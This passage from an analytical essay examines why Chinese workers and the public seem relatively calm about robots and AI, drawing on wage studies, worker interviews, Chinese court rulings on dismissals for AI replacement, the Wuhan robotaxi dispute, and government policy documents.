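Simple comparisons could mislead, because Chinese firms might buy robots in response to a boom or a labour shortage, either of which would also affect jobs and pay. Giuntella and colleagues therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries to isolate the part of the increase in China's robot use that came from better technology.

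A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between cities and years, lowered the chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81%. Among people who stayed in work, hourly earnings fell by about 8% and monthly hours rose by 8%. Annual earnings did not change significantly.

People with little education lost the most. Employment fell by 7.2 points among those who had not gone beyond middle school, while people with at least three years of college saw no significant effect. Younger workers were more likely to take technical training. Workers aged 45 to 59 lost more than younger ones, and some of them retired early. Machines therefore seem to have pushed some older workers out in these cities, which does not fit well with the idea that they only fill jobs that older workers leave.

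The researchers found no significant effect on migration. If workers often responded to robots by moving to another city, as the exit-option argument suggests they could, the researchers should have seen some sign of it. But household panels lose track of migrants who move more easily than anyone else, so the survey may have missed some of these moves.

The evidence on employment is stronger than the evidence on hourly pay. The pay data stop in 2014, and the European figures predict Chinese robot exposure much less well in that smaller sample. Workers also reported their own hours, so anyone who overstated them would appear to work longer and earn less per hour than they really did.

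Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, used the same panel and found more favourable results. Between 2014 and 2022, people in provinces with more exposure to imported robots had higher incomes and higher-status jobs. But their main comparison is between provinces, and those with the most robots tend to be industrial ones that may already have paid more. Giuntella and colleagues compared the same workers over time, which better separates the effect of robots from that of living in a rich place. The newer result could still reflect a real change if robots created more work in later years.

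Niño Zarazúa and Wang also measured how much of the work in each occupation is routine, and so easier to automate. People with a rural hukou do considerably more routine work than people with an urban one. A rural hukou may also be a local one, as for someone from a village outside Dongguan, but most of the migrants in Guangdong's factories come from the countryside. So the migrants, who worry less about machines, probably have jobs that are easier to automate.

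### How workers and wage data can both be right

Workers told Wu and Sun that automation had improved their jobs. Giuntella and colleagues found that robots reduced employment and hourly pay, but both findings could be true of the same city.

People mostly notice their monthly pay. A worker who earns 20 yuan an hour for 220 hours a month takes home 4,400 yuan. If hourly pay falls by 8% and hours rise by 8%, monthly pay is 4,372 yuan, almost the same. This worker could honestly say no if asked whether pay had fallen.

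Workers also cannot see what would have happened without the robots. Suppose wages rise by 10% in a city with few robots and by 4% in one with many. Workers in the second city will report that their pay rose, while an economist who compares the two cities will conclude that robots held wages down. Chinese wages had been growing for decades, so this could account for much of the disagreement about pay.

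The losses may also fall on people at other factories. Wu and Sun cite research from France and Spain in which firms that bought robots grew, while competitors without robots lost jobs. A survey of workers at factories with new robots would then cover only the firms that grew. A study of whole cities also includes workers at competing factories that lost orders, and young people whom neither kind of factory hired.

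The workers' answers are still good evidence on whether a machine has made work lighter or safer, which wage data cannot measure, but they are poor evidence on how many jobs a city has lost. For a study of attitudes, the answers may matter more, because people form their opinions from what they see at work, not by comparing their city with one that has no robots.

### A weaker job market since the fieldwork

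The exit-option argument implies that workers will worry more about machines when other jobs are harder to find, even if the machines stay the same. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that a weak labour market has since made fears of displacement by AI particularly urgent, though these vary by sector. Factory workers may still be better placed than office workers if most manufacturers remain short of staff. But the delivery and driving jobs that migrants named as fallbacks will be less attractive if unemployed people from other sectors also turn to them.

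An engineer who maintains robotic production lines in Guangdong told the news site Sixth Tone that the workforce on a line always shrinks by about 15% after automation. He added that mid-career colleagues, who have families to look after, have little time to retrain. They resemble the workers in their thirties who were the most worried in Lei's interviews.

Wu and Sun suggest that exit options could also explain why American factory workers may be more hostile to automation than Chinese ones. A unionised car worker in Michigan has high pay and good benefits and would struggle to find another job like it. Wu and Sun did not survey American workers, so this is a hypothesis. If it is correct, better insurance and secure contracts would give Chinese migrants more reason to fear robots, even as the workforce shrinks.

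## Office, service and young workers in China: reporting, court cases and essays

Factory owners in Guangdong struggled to replace workers who left. Programmers, translators and drivers in China's cities are much easier to replace, because many other people want their jobs. If Chinese people are calm about machines because workers are scarce, people in these trades should be less calm. Most of the evidence about them comes from news reports, court rulings and essays. A single case can show that a worry exists and what a person fears losing, but not how common the worry is, because reporters look for people with a story to tell and courts hear only from those who sue.

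### Programmers and translators

ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press report from August, begins with Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing. His boss asked him whether AI could soon replace programmers, and two weeks later the company laid him off, along with about 160 colleagues. The timing suggests that AI was a reason, but this is Fei's account, and companies also lay people off when business is bad.

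Fei had doubted that AI could program well enough, although his bosses thought it nearly could. He now thinks most mid-level programmers are replaceable. But he hasn't turned against the technology, and told the reporters that "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". While he decides what to do next, he makes short videos about ordinary people's lives, which don't earn him a living.

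Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, helps train an AI model to translate. This has brought him more work for now, so he could truthfully tell a pollster that AI had been good for his job this year, even though he says pay in the industry is less than half what it was years ago.

Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum in Beijing, told the Associated Press that there seems to be far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, and that people who worry about being replaced are often eager to try starting a business with AI. Fei and Du are not quite that eager, but both adapted to the threat.

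Other figures in the same report suggest that such cases will become more common. According to the market research firm IDC, the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI models and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Chinese media reported that producers made about 75% fewer live-action short dramas for mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as AI-generated video spread. The IDC figure is weak evidence about jobs because it includes companies that use AI to search their manuals as well as those that have replaced their designers with it.

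The trade union newspaper Workers' Daily (2026) reported in February that AI replacing jobs was a hot topic among union delegates at Shanghai's annual political meetings. It cited data from the recruitment site Zhaopin, in which 10.3% of working people said their company already had "digital human" employees. Nearly half of these digital employees presented livestreams, answered customers or helped shoppers, jobs that many young people do.

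### When AI takes over a job, can the company dismiss the worker?

Chinese arbitrators and courts have ruled for several workers whose employers dismissed them because AI could do their work. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the best-known case, that of a man surnamed Zhou. He joined an AI company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked the output of language models and filtered out illegal or private content until the models took over that work.

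The company offered Zhou a more junior post at 15,000 yuan, a pay cut of 40%. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan, roughly a year's salary. Zhou wanted more and won at arbitration, which Chinese law requires before a labour dispute can go to court. The company then lost in a district court and again on appeal.

The two sides disagreed about Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer end a contract if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that it can no longer be carried out, and if the employer and worker have tried and failed to agree on new terms. The worker then gets 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, plus severance, as CBL Translations explains. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double the severance.

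In an earlier case in Beijing, a worker surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024 his company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department, and at the end of that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrators applied guidelines that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission had issued in April 2024. Under these, a change counts as objective only if it was unforeseeable and outside the employer's ordinary business decisions. The news site Huanqiu lists typical examples, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces a company to move.

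Adopting AI did not meet this test, because the company had chosen to do it in order to compete. The arbitrators saw new technology as a normal business risk that employers should bear, and held that the company had shifted it onto Liu. The company also had too little evidence that it had tried to agree on new terms with him. Two courts upheld the decision.

The judges in Hangzhou reached the same result. They found that Zhou's company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) adds that the court suggested retraining workers or moving them to suitable posts.

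These rulings do not ban companies from replacing people with AI. Liu and Zhou won money but did not get their old jobs back, and an employer can still pay a worker to leave by mutual agreement. Taylor Wessing also points to Article 41, which allows an employer that follows a set procedure to lay off 20 or more people, or at least a tenth of its staff, after a "major technological innovation". A company may therefore be able to replace 160 programmers legally, even though replacing one map collector may break the law.

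Courts elsewhere could also decide differently. CBL Translations notes that courts have wide discretion over what counts as a change in circumstances, and that an old list of examples from the labour ministry includes restructuring and changes of business model. A switch to AI could well count as either. Chinese courts are not bound by each other's rulings in the way American courts are, although officials publish "typical cases" to guide them. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports growing calls for a comprehensive law on AI.

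Some disputes raise questions that the Labour Contract Law hardly covers. According to media reports cited in the Hangzhou government's account, a company in Shandong used an AI replica of a former employee to continue his work. Wang Tianyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says such practices make it unclear who counts as a party to an employment relationship. They also give workers a reason to be wary of recording how they do their jobs.

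Legal protection might make Chinese employees less afraid of AI, but it explains little of the optimism in the polls. Random samples had already found Chinese people hopeful about AI in 2019, well before the Beijing authorities publicised Liu's case in December 2025. The rulings also do nothing for freelance translators or for graduates who haven't found a job. They may even make it harder for graduates to find one, since a company that finds dismissals expensive can shrink by not filling vacancies. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reported in August that workers were still worried.

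### Driverless taxis in Wuhan

Labour contracts cannot protect taxi drivers from cheaper competitors. The technology company Baidu has run a driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people, since August 2022. By the summer of 2024 the service had become a national controversy.

Digital Watch's *Driverless taxis gain traction in Wuhan amid controversy and competition* describes a letter that a local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe, sent to the city's transport authority in late June 2024. The company asked for limits on driverless taxis because of lost jobs and income. Four of 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income, according to the Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reported that the company also wanted more restrictions on where driverless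 taxis could go, and complained in a statement that technology "makes the lower class hungry". A taxi company has its own revenue to protect, so the letter doesn't only reflect what drivers thought.

The drivers' main problem was that driverless taxis were cheaper. Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China* reports that a ten-kilometre trip cost 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver from a ride-hailing app and 4 to 16 yuan in a driverless taxi. But Baidu was subsidising its fares. Fortune describes a trip of almost ten kilometres that cost about 14 yuan after a discount of nearly 26 yuan, so the full fare would have been about 40 yuan. At that price, most passengers would probably have chosen a human driver.

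The number of rides drivers had lost was still small. If Baidu had 500 driverless taxis and each completed 20 trips a day, the highest figure local authorities gave, the fleet made 10,000 trips a day. That equals the work of about 760 ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan, who averaged 13.2 trips a day. The city had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, in addition to those working through apps. Drivers had more reason to fear further growth of the fleet, to which Baidu planned to add 1,000 vehicles by the end of the year.

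After one of the cars hit a pedestrian in July, the argument spread across Chinese social media. In response to what it called rumours, the city's transport bureau said that the taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that Baidu had 400 driverless taxis in the city, not 1,000. City officials did not answer Fortune's questions about jobs, and Baidu declined to comment. Baidu had dismissed some complaints about accidents as "malicious". MLex's *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan* (2024) reported that the central government had taken no public position.

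Drivers disagreed about how worried to be. Feng Zhengming, who drove for the ride-hailing company Didi, thought a robot was less flexible than a person. In Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, Robotaxis Put China's Self-Driving Ambitions to the Test*, a driver called Shu Zhan was proud of the city's progress but said the robotaxis caused serious disruption. Another driver, surnamed Wu, expected robotaxis to spread. When asked if this concerned him, he said that complaints meant nothing and that "the only thing we can do is adapt".

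A pollster who asked Wu whether driverless cars were a form of progress would record a yes but miss that he saw no way of stopping them. His answer could therefore be mistaken for calm.

Wuhan had plenty of drivers. NBC New York reported that China had more than 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in May 2024, about twice as many as in July 2021. The working-age population shrank over the same period. Some of the new drivers had lost jobs in other sectors, and Wuhan had warned that the trade was becoming saturated. The ageing explanation would predict public anger about automation in a trade with too many workers, as happened here. But this is only one dispute, and unsafe driving and traffic jams were also part of it.

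A technical failure eventually stopped the cars. On 31 March 2026 a fault in Baidu's cloud system left many of them stationary in the middle of the road with passengers inside. Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The central government then stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Without them, companies could not enlarge their fleets or expand to new cities, The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* said.

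Some cities have since resumed issuing permits, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, and by 3 August passengers in three districts of Wuhan could book the cars again. Officials acted within weeks when the vehicles blocked traffic, but the drivers' complaints about income had not led to a similar halt in the previous two years.

Li and Li (2024), two management scholars in Shanghai, studied the Wuhan dispute and recommended controlling the pace at which cities introduce driverless cars and giving more help to drivers who lose their work.

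### The fear of missing the last bus

In an essay in Asterisk, Zilan Qian traces attitudes like Wu's to the layoffs of the late 1990s, when the government closed, merged or restructured state-owned companies that were losing money. More than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Many lost much more than their wages, because their employers had also provided housing, medical care and schools.

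Other people were getting rich at the same time, and the economy of the Pearl River Delta in Guangdong grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Qian argues that because neighbours' fortunes diverged so quickly, people came to explain success and failure by individual effort. Officials described the reforms as inevitable. If nobody can stop a change, it makes sense to join it before others do. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting fear of missing out a "last bus" mentality.

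In Qian's account, people have since treated one thing after another as the last bus. Around 2000 it was learning English, and in the late 2010s it was learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their devices. Many did so despite government warnings about its security, so obedience to the government cannot explain their behaviour. But the 250,000 who paid for courses are fewer than one in 5,000 Chinese people, and plenty of Americans buy AI courses too.

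Qian also argues that the usual poll questions cannot distinguish liking AI from believing that one has to accept it. A person might call AI beneficial in the way that a Chinese parent in 2001 called English beneficial, whether or not the child would ever speak it. This criticism is fair for questions about benefits, trust and acceptance. It applies less well to the Ipsos question on excitement, to which 83% of Chinese respondents said yes, and to Edelman's finding that 54% felt enthusiastic or passionate about AI, because few people would use those words for something they merely put up with.

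Other survey results are mixed. Most respondents in the Tencent and Fudan survey worried that people who understood AI better would replace them, as Qian would expect. But only 26% of Edelman's Chinese respondents thought generative AI would leave people like them behind, about half the American share. Both findings could be true if people worry about the competition but expect to keep up with it.

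If memories of the 1990s matter most, attitudes should differ between people who were working then and people who were not yet born, and between the north-east and the Pearl River Delta. But Edelman found almost no difference in trust in AI between Chinese adults under 35 and those aged 55 and over. Qian argues that the mentality has spread across regions and classes. That may be right, but the explanation is then much harder to test, because it predicts the same attitude for almost everyone. AI is also popular in India and Nigeria, which did not go through China's layoffs.

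A better test would be to ask people whether they would still want to use AI if their colleagues and competitors did not. If most Chinese optimists said yes, fear of falling behind could not be the main reason for their optimism. Researchers could also tell a random half of the sample that few people in their occupation use AI, and see whether that half is less enthusiastic than the other.

openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* places the fear further back in history and attaches it to the country as well as the individual. Chinese schools teach that foreign powers defeated and plundered China in the nineteenth century because it was slow to industrialise. Many older people also remember being poor. The essay's author concludes that Chinese people are reluctant but pragmatic optimists who think their country cannot afford to fall behind again. An ageing population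 appears in the essay as one of several economic problems that the government hopes AI will ease, but it is not the main reason given for public attitudes.

The author relies partly on conversations during a visit to China, some of them with successful technology entrepreneurs. Such people have benefited from rapid change, so their views may not be typical.

The author also thinks fear of job losses is milder in China because the country is about a year behind the United States in AI and the excitement around it. If the optimism comes from memories of poverty and national weakness, it should survive a wave of AI layoffs, but if it comes from not having seen many layoffs yet, it should fade as they spread. The author thinks this could happen within a year or two.

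### Young people in China and the United States

Wei, a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, argues instead that young Chinese feel less threatened by AI than young Americans because their economic outlook and job prospects differ. In a 2025 Harvard poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Gallup found that 48% of Generation Z workers in the US thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, up 11 percentage points from a year earlier.

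For China, Wei cites a survey of more than 7,000 people in which concern about AI displacing jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.4%. The most common concern, at 45.8%, was that people who rely too much on AI would lose their own abilities. Respondents seem to have picked their concerns from a list, which usually produces lower figures than asking directly about one threat, as the Harvard poll did. The 20-point difference between 59% and 39% is therefore a poor measure of how far the two countries differ.

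Concern fell while youth unemployment was near its record high, so job prospects at the time are unlikely to explain the fall.

Wei's argument is stronger if the important difference is what young people blame for a bad job market. Finding work was already very hard for Chinese graduates in 2023, before most companies used language models. The openDemocracy essay lists falling property prices, stagnant pay and a difficult job market among China's troubles, and says people do not see AI as the direct cause of any of them. A young American who expected to get an office job easily may be more likely to blame AI.

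This version would be hard to defend if jobless graduates in China blamed AI as often as American ones do and still felt optimistic about it. Researchers could also compare language graduates with nurses within China. The Associated Press reports that foreign-language degrees are losing popularity as translation tools spread, so language graduates can see AI hurting their job prospects, while nurses have much less to fear from it so far. If the language graduates were as hopeful about AI as the nurses, job prospects would probably not explain much of the difference between China and the United States either.

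## How Chinese officials, state media and economists link automation to a shrinking workforce

In press reports and essays, Chinese workers and commentators rarely mention ageing when they explain why people accept AI. If the public nevertheless sees machines as substitutes for missing workers, the idea probably came from the government, which has promoted automation for more than a decade. Official documents mention labour shortages, but they give far more space to growth, industrial strength and foreign competition, and they seldom connect machines with an ageing population.

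### A slogan about replacing people

The best-known official phrase about automation is "replace humans with robots" (*jiqi huanren*). According to *Little to Lose*, it has appeared in government publications since 2012. In 2012 and 2013, two national ministries published guidance on promoting automation. In 2014, Dongguan's city government set up a fund to help companies replace people with robots. Other local governments also began to subsidise automation, usually by rebating 10% to 30% of the equipment's price.

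An American governor would be unlikely to campaign on this slogan. Chinese state media boasted about how much labour factories had saved. Robots were spreading as labour ran short and wages rose, so a manager with unfilled jobs could take the slogan as an offer of help. But it gives no reason for replacing anyone, and a worker could just as easily feel threatened by it.

The rebates also make it harder to tell why firms automated. Suppose a robot costs 200,000 yuan and replaces a worker who costs 60,000 yuan a year. It pays for itself in about three years and four months, or a year sooner with a 30% rebate. A rise in wages to about 86,000 yuan would have the same effect, so a firm that bought a robot in 2015 may have been short of workers, attracted by the subsidy, or both. Wu and Sun say it is unclear how much the policies sped up adoption.

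### Made in China 2025 and foreign competition

National leaders backed these local efforts in May 2015, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Made in China 2025* (2015), a ten-year programme to strengthen manufacturing. The programme opened by arguing that history proves "there will be no country and no nation" without strong manufacturing. It argued that China's factories were large but not strong, depended heavily on foreign countries for key technologies, and faced a "two-way squeeze" from rich countries rebuilding their industry and developing countries attracting factories of their own.

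In this opening analysis, the State Council listed rising labour costs alongside environmental limits and slower growth in investment and exports. A shrinking supply of young workers can push up wages, but so can thirty years of economic growth, and the State Council did not separate the two. It presented expensive labour as a threat to competitiveness, which would be a reason to automate even in a country with a young population.

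The programme alarmed governments abroad. A local official joked to Wu and Sun that it had attracted too much negative attention from the United States and Europe, so officials now preferred to talk about "intelligent manufacturing". Premier Li Keqiang left the programme's name out of his annual address in March 2019, although the policies continued. Chinese officials therefore choose their words partly for foreign readers, and may be writing about competition with the United States even when they do not mention it.

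### A recurring clause about labour shortages

The government extended its programme from factories to the whole economy in August 2025 with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its main reasons are higher productivity and new sources of growth. Experts and executives quoted in China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gave similar reasons and added that the policy would confirm China's position as a global power in innovation.

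AI Plus contains one clause on labour shortages and does not include the word "ageing". Officials then used nearly the same clause in the current five-year plan, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, and in the State Council General Office's guidelines on AI and employment (2026).

| Document | Where AI should go | What officials want to introduce |
|---|---|---|
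| AI Plus, August 2025 | "positions subject to labor shortages and high-risk environments" | AI agents and other new ways of working |
| Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | "sectors facing labor shortages or high-risk working conditions" | Robots and other machines guided by AI |
| Employment guidelines, October 2026 | Jobs that are short of workers or dangerous, as a priority | AI in general |

The clause shows that officials see machines as a way to fill vacancies. But in all three documents it also covers dangerous work, which is unrelated to demography. Jobs can also go unfilled because they are badly paid or unpleasant. The Guangdong factories that lost half their production workers every year would have fallen under the clause even if China's population had been growing.

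Robots appear elsewhere in the five-year plan mainly as products. The planners list robotics among the emerging industries that China should develop, and want to bring humanoid robots to market faster. When they describe China's situation, they mention that "changes in the demographic structure" create new challenges for the economy. They also count "abundant human resources" among the country's strengths, and describe considerable pressure on employment and incomes. Read alone, this part of the plan gives the impression that China has too few jobs and too little demand.

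Demography is easier to see in the plan's targets. Economic growth roughly equals growth in output per worker plus growth in the number of workers. According to the plan, China's economy grew by 5% in 2025 and labour productivity by 6.1%. If productivity means output per worker, the number of people in work must have fallen by about 1%, slightly more than the 0.8% fall in the working-age population. The planners expect productivity to keep growing faster than the economy until 2030, which is possible only if the number of workers keeps falling.

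The planners seem to expect machines, better skills and other improvements to make up for a smaller workforce. Few members of the public will work out the decline in workers that the target implies, and the target doesn't show whether those workers will retire or be replaced by machines.

### Robots for elderly care

Chinese policy connects ageing with machines most directly in elderly care. In June 2025 the ministries for industry and civil affairs announced a pilot programme, running to 2027, in which companies develop care robots and test them with older people. AI Plus lists elderly care among the uses of AI, along with childcare, help for disabled people and emotional companionship. The five-year plan promotes "intelligent assistive devices" and automated service systems in larger care homes.

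These are small items in the plan's chapter on ageing, which is mostly about care homes, long-term care insurance, the higher retirement age and the "silver economy" (goods and services for older people). One of the plan's headline targets is to raise the share of care-home beds equipped for nursing from 68% to 73% by 2030. The chapter contains no argument that robots should replace retiring workers.

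The government also hopes to expand employment in elderly care and other services up to 2030, according to Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable*. A robot that lifts patients might make care jobs easier and help to attract workers, so the two aims are compatible. But officials would have less reason to look for industries that can absorb more workers if they expected a general labour shortage.

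Support for care robots is also a poor guide to attitudes to automation at work. Someone may welcome a machine that watches over their father at night and still fear their employer's new software.

### The October 2026 guidelines

Chinese officials expressed more concern about jobs during 2026. In January the labour ministry announced that it would publish a document on AI's effect on employment (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*). In its five-year employment plan, released in June, the State Council promised to stabilise jobs in labour-intensive industries such as textiles, light manufacturing and construction. The plan's Chinese text describes the main problem as a mismatch between the available workers and the jobs on offer, not a lack of workers. The plan also orders the state to track how AI creates and destroys work, according to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year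 plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs*.

The promised document, dated 16 October, came out on 23 October. It sets out 18 tasks for provincial governments and national ministries. Under the sixth, they are to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, they are to be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of adoption, and to keep the impact on workers as small as possible.

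In AI Plus, the clause on labour shortages was one more reason to use AI. Here it helps to decide where AI should go first, and industries with many workers who could be displaced should move more slowly. This resembles the ageing explanation because it implies that automation is easier to accept where workers are scarce, but the text never mentions ageing or a shrinking population.

The two halves of the instruction can also conflict. Many of the Guangdong factories that complained of labour shortages were in labour-intensive industries. A local official deciding whether a clothing factory should automate could cite the shortage as a reason to hurry or the number of sewing jobs as a reason to wait.

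Other tasks concern displaced workers. The government encourages companies to create a "buffer period" by warning workers before introducing AI on a large scale and helping them move to other work. When an AI project needs official permission to enter a market and could eliminate many jobs, reviewers should assess the risk to employment at the same time. Driverless taxis seem an obvious example, though the guidelines do not name them. Officials must also add AI to their plans for preventing mass unemployment.

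The guidelines set no numerical limits or penalties, so their effect will depend on local governments, many of which have spent years competing to attract AI companies. The guidelines also include instructions for officials to push ahead with AI Plus and expand AI courses at universities. Farquharson writes in the newsletter Sinification that the position still strongly favours spreading AI, but with more time for retraining. He adds that such a clear call from a high-level body to slow adoption is new.

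English-language readers could easily have missed the change. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) mentions the aim of reducing displacement, but omits both the call for caution in labour-intensive industries and the priority for jobs short of workers. It adds that new AI-related job postings on the recruitment site Maimai rose by 789% in a year, but does not give the number of postings. The Chinese news site ifeng, by contrast, put the aim of easing displacement in its headline. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* included both omitted points in English four days later.

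### Economists worry about spending as well as jobs

Many of the Chinese economists in Farquharson's survey think ageing could encourage firms to automate. But they do not assume that a smaller workforce will make automation painless, because ageing can also reduce demand for services. For example, a restaurant in a shrinking town may find it harder to hire a cook, but it does not need a robot if its customers decline at the same rate as the supply of cooks.

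Replacing workers with machines could reduce demand further. Suppose a factory worker earns 6,000 yuan a month and spends 4,800. A machine replaces her, and she finds delivery work that pays 4,000 yuan, of which she spends 3,600. Shops lose 1,200 yuan of sales a month unless her old employer, the machine's maker and customers who now pay lower prices together spend that much more. If they save the money instead, other firms sell less and have more reason to cut costs by replacing their own workers. Several of the economists fear such a cycle because Chinese consumers already spend too little to buy what the country's factories can produce.

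If the same worker had retired, her income would have fallen with or without the machine. The machine would have kept up the factory's output without costing anyone their wages, and part of that output could have paid for her pension. So it matters a great deal whether machines arrive as people retire or before they do. Both seem likely to happen at once in China, with machine operators retiring from factories that cannot find new workers while software takes over the tasks of office workers in their thirties.

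Almost all the economists in the survey expect AI to hurt employment and incomes in the near term, but they disagree about how many jobs it will create in the long run. The survey may overstate how worried economists are, since those who see no problem have less reason to write about it. Several economists in the survey also think AI could restart productivity growth now that further investment in buildings and equipment brings smaller returns.

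The economists are also unsure whether the government can pay for the remedies it proposes. Some suggest "skills accounts", funded by the state, employers and employees, to pay for retraining. Others discuss a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, but worry that it would discourage firms from modernising. One warns that social security reforms could take ten to twenty years, by which time weak spending and falling prices might have become entrenched.

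Scholars who advise the government share some of these concerns. In January 2026 Gao, Yuan and Li of Liaoning University wrote in an internal policy brief that manufacturers that adopted AI needed fewer workers, and that their demand for labour was splitting between jobs at the top and jobs at the bottom. Cai Fang, an economist known for his work on how China's large working-age population drove growth, told a conference in 2026 that AI's effect on employment was highly uncertain. According to Yicai Global, he wants to prepare institutions before AI affects jobs and to develop services, where productivity is low but demand can grow. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state planning institute, proposed regulating the displacement of workers where it does not benefit society.

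### What state media tell the public

Few people read State Council documents, so the public learns the government's reasons mostly through the media. AI Plus ends with an instruction to build a social consensus by strengthening "propaganda and guidance". The Chinese word for propaganda also covers ordinary publicity, but the government clearly intends to influence opinion.

Ageing plays little part in state media's reassurances about jobs. After the labour ministry's announcement in January 2026, a commentary by Qiu Chaoyi on the news site Huanqiu asked whether people's jobs were still safe. Qiu argued that steam engines, assembly lines and the "replace humans with robots" campaign all eliminated jobs and raised fears of mass unemployment, but that new jobs followed each time. He cited more than 70 new occupations that the government had recognised in five years, and 12.67 million new urban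 jobs in 2025. The urban jobs figure does not subtract jobs lost to layoffs. Qiu told workers that anxiety is useless and that they should improve their skills.

Qiu told readers that technology creates jobs, which Western optimists also say. This argument would be the same in a country with a growing population. Qiu did not use the ageing explanation, that machines will do the work of the generation born in the 1960s as it retires.

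Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites the finding that 69% of people in China think the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. It suggests three possible reasons: practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal protection, and a society used to rapid change. It does not list ageing as a reason. The article is a short item for foreign audiences, not research, but a state news agency would have had good reason to include a demographic argument if the government relied heavily on one.

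Farquharson describes People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, as similarly confident. It has called for "lifelong learning" and presented data labelling, AI video production and the training of industrial robots as promising new work. Some social media users who have looked into these jobs describe low pay, repetitive tasks and training certificates that employers do not value.

### Does media use make people optimistic?

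Cui and Wu's survey is the best-known evidence that this message reaches the public. In it, heavier media users in China saw more benefits in AI than lighter users did, but not more or fewer risks. This is what we would expect if Chinese media praised AI and said little about its dangers.

But the same pattern could appear even if the media had persuaded nobody, because people who already like technology may read more about it. Suppose 90% of technology fans and 50% of everyone else see benefits in AI, and nothing they read changes their minds. If 80% of heavy media users and 40% of light users are fans, then 82% of heavy users and 66% of light users will see benefits, a 16-point gap that comes entirely from who chooses to read the news.

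Living in a large city could also produce the link, because people there may follow more news and use more AI services. Trust in the government could too, because it may lead people to watch state television and to like the technologies the government promotes. Researchers can adjust for these differences if they measure them, but a single survey still cannot show whether the reading or the optimism came first.

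An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show randomly chosen people ordinary Chinese news stories about AI, give others stories about something else, and compare the two groups' views a few weeks later. To test the ageing explanation, they would need two kinds of AI story, one in which robots replace retiring workers and another in which robots simply make the country richer. If both kinds had the same effect, the demographic argument would add nothing to the stories' influence on people's views.

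Recent campaigns also cannot fully explain Chinese optimism about AI, since Chinese people were already hopeful about it in 2019, six years before AI Plus. Earlier official enthusiasm for robots and technology could have contributed, but it was mostly about growth and national strength. That focus fits the belief in national progress that Lei found among low-skilled workers in Guangdong.

### How other governments describe automation

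The Japanese government has made the demographic case for robots much more openly than the Chinese government has. Its New Robot Strategy of 2015, published a few months before Made in China 2025, presented robots as a response to low birth rates, ageing and a shrinking working-age population, and made nursing care one of its priorities. The strategy also aimed to keep Japan's robot industry ahead of foreign rivals.

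Germany's government also worries about ageing, but its 2022 skilled labour strategy relied on training, higher employment, better working conditions and immigration. Automation was not one of its five main areas. China admits very few foreign workers, so it depends more on later retirement and higher productivity.

In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about winning a technological race. It promised that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it, and the main shortage it addressed was of electricians and technicians to build and run data centres. American officials thus talk about rivalry more bluntly than Chinese officials, and are more careful to deny that machines will replace people.

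Japan's government has argued much more often than China's that automation is needed because workers are scarce. Yet polls conflict on whether the Japanese welcome machines, and in recent online polls Chinese respondents are far more enthusiastic than Japanese ones. This suggests that people do not simply adopt their government's reasons.

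## Does ageing lead to automation? Economic theory and adoption data

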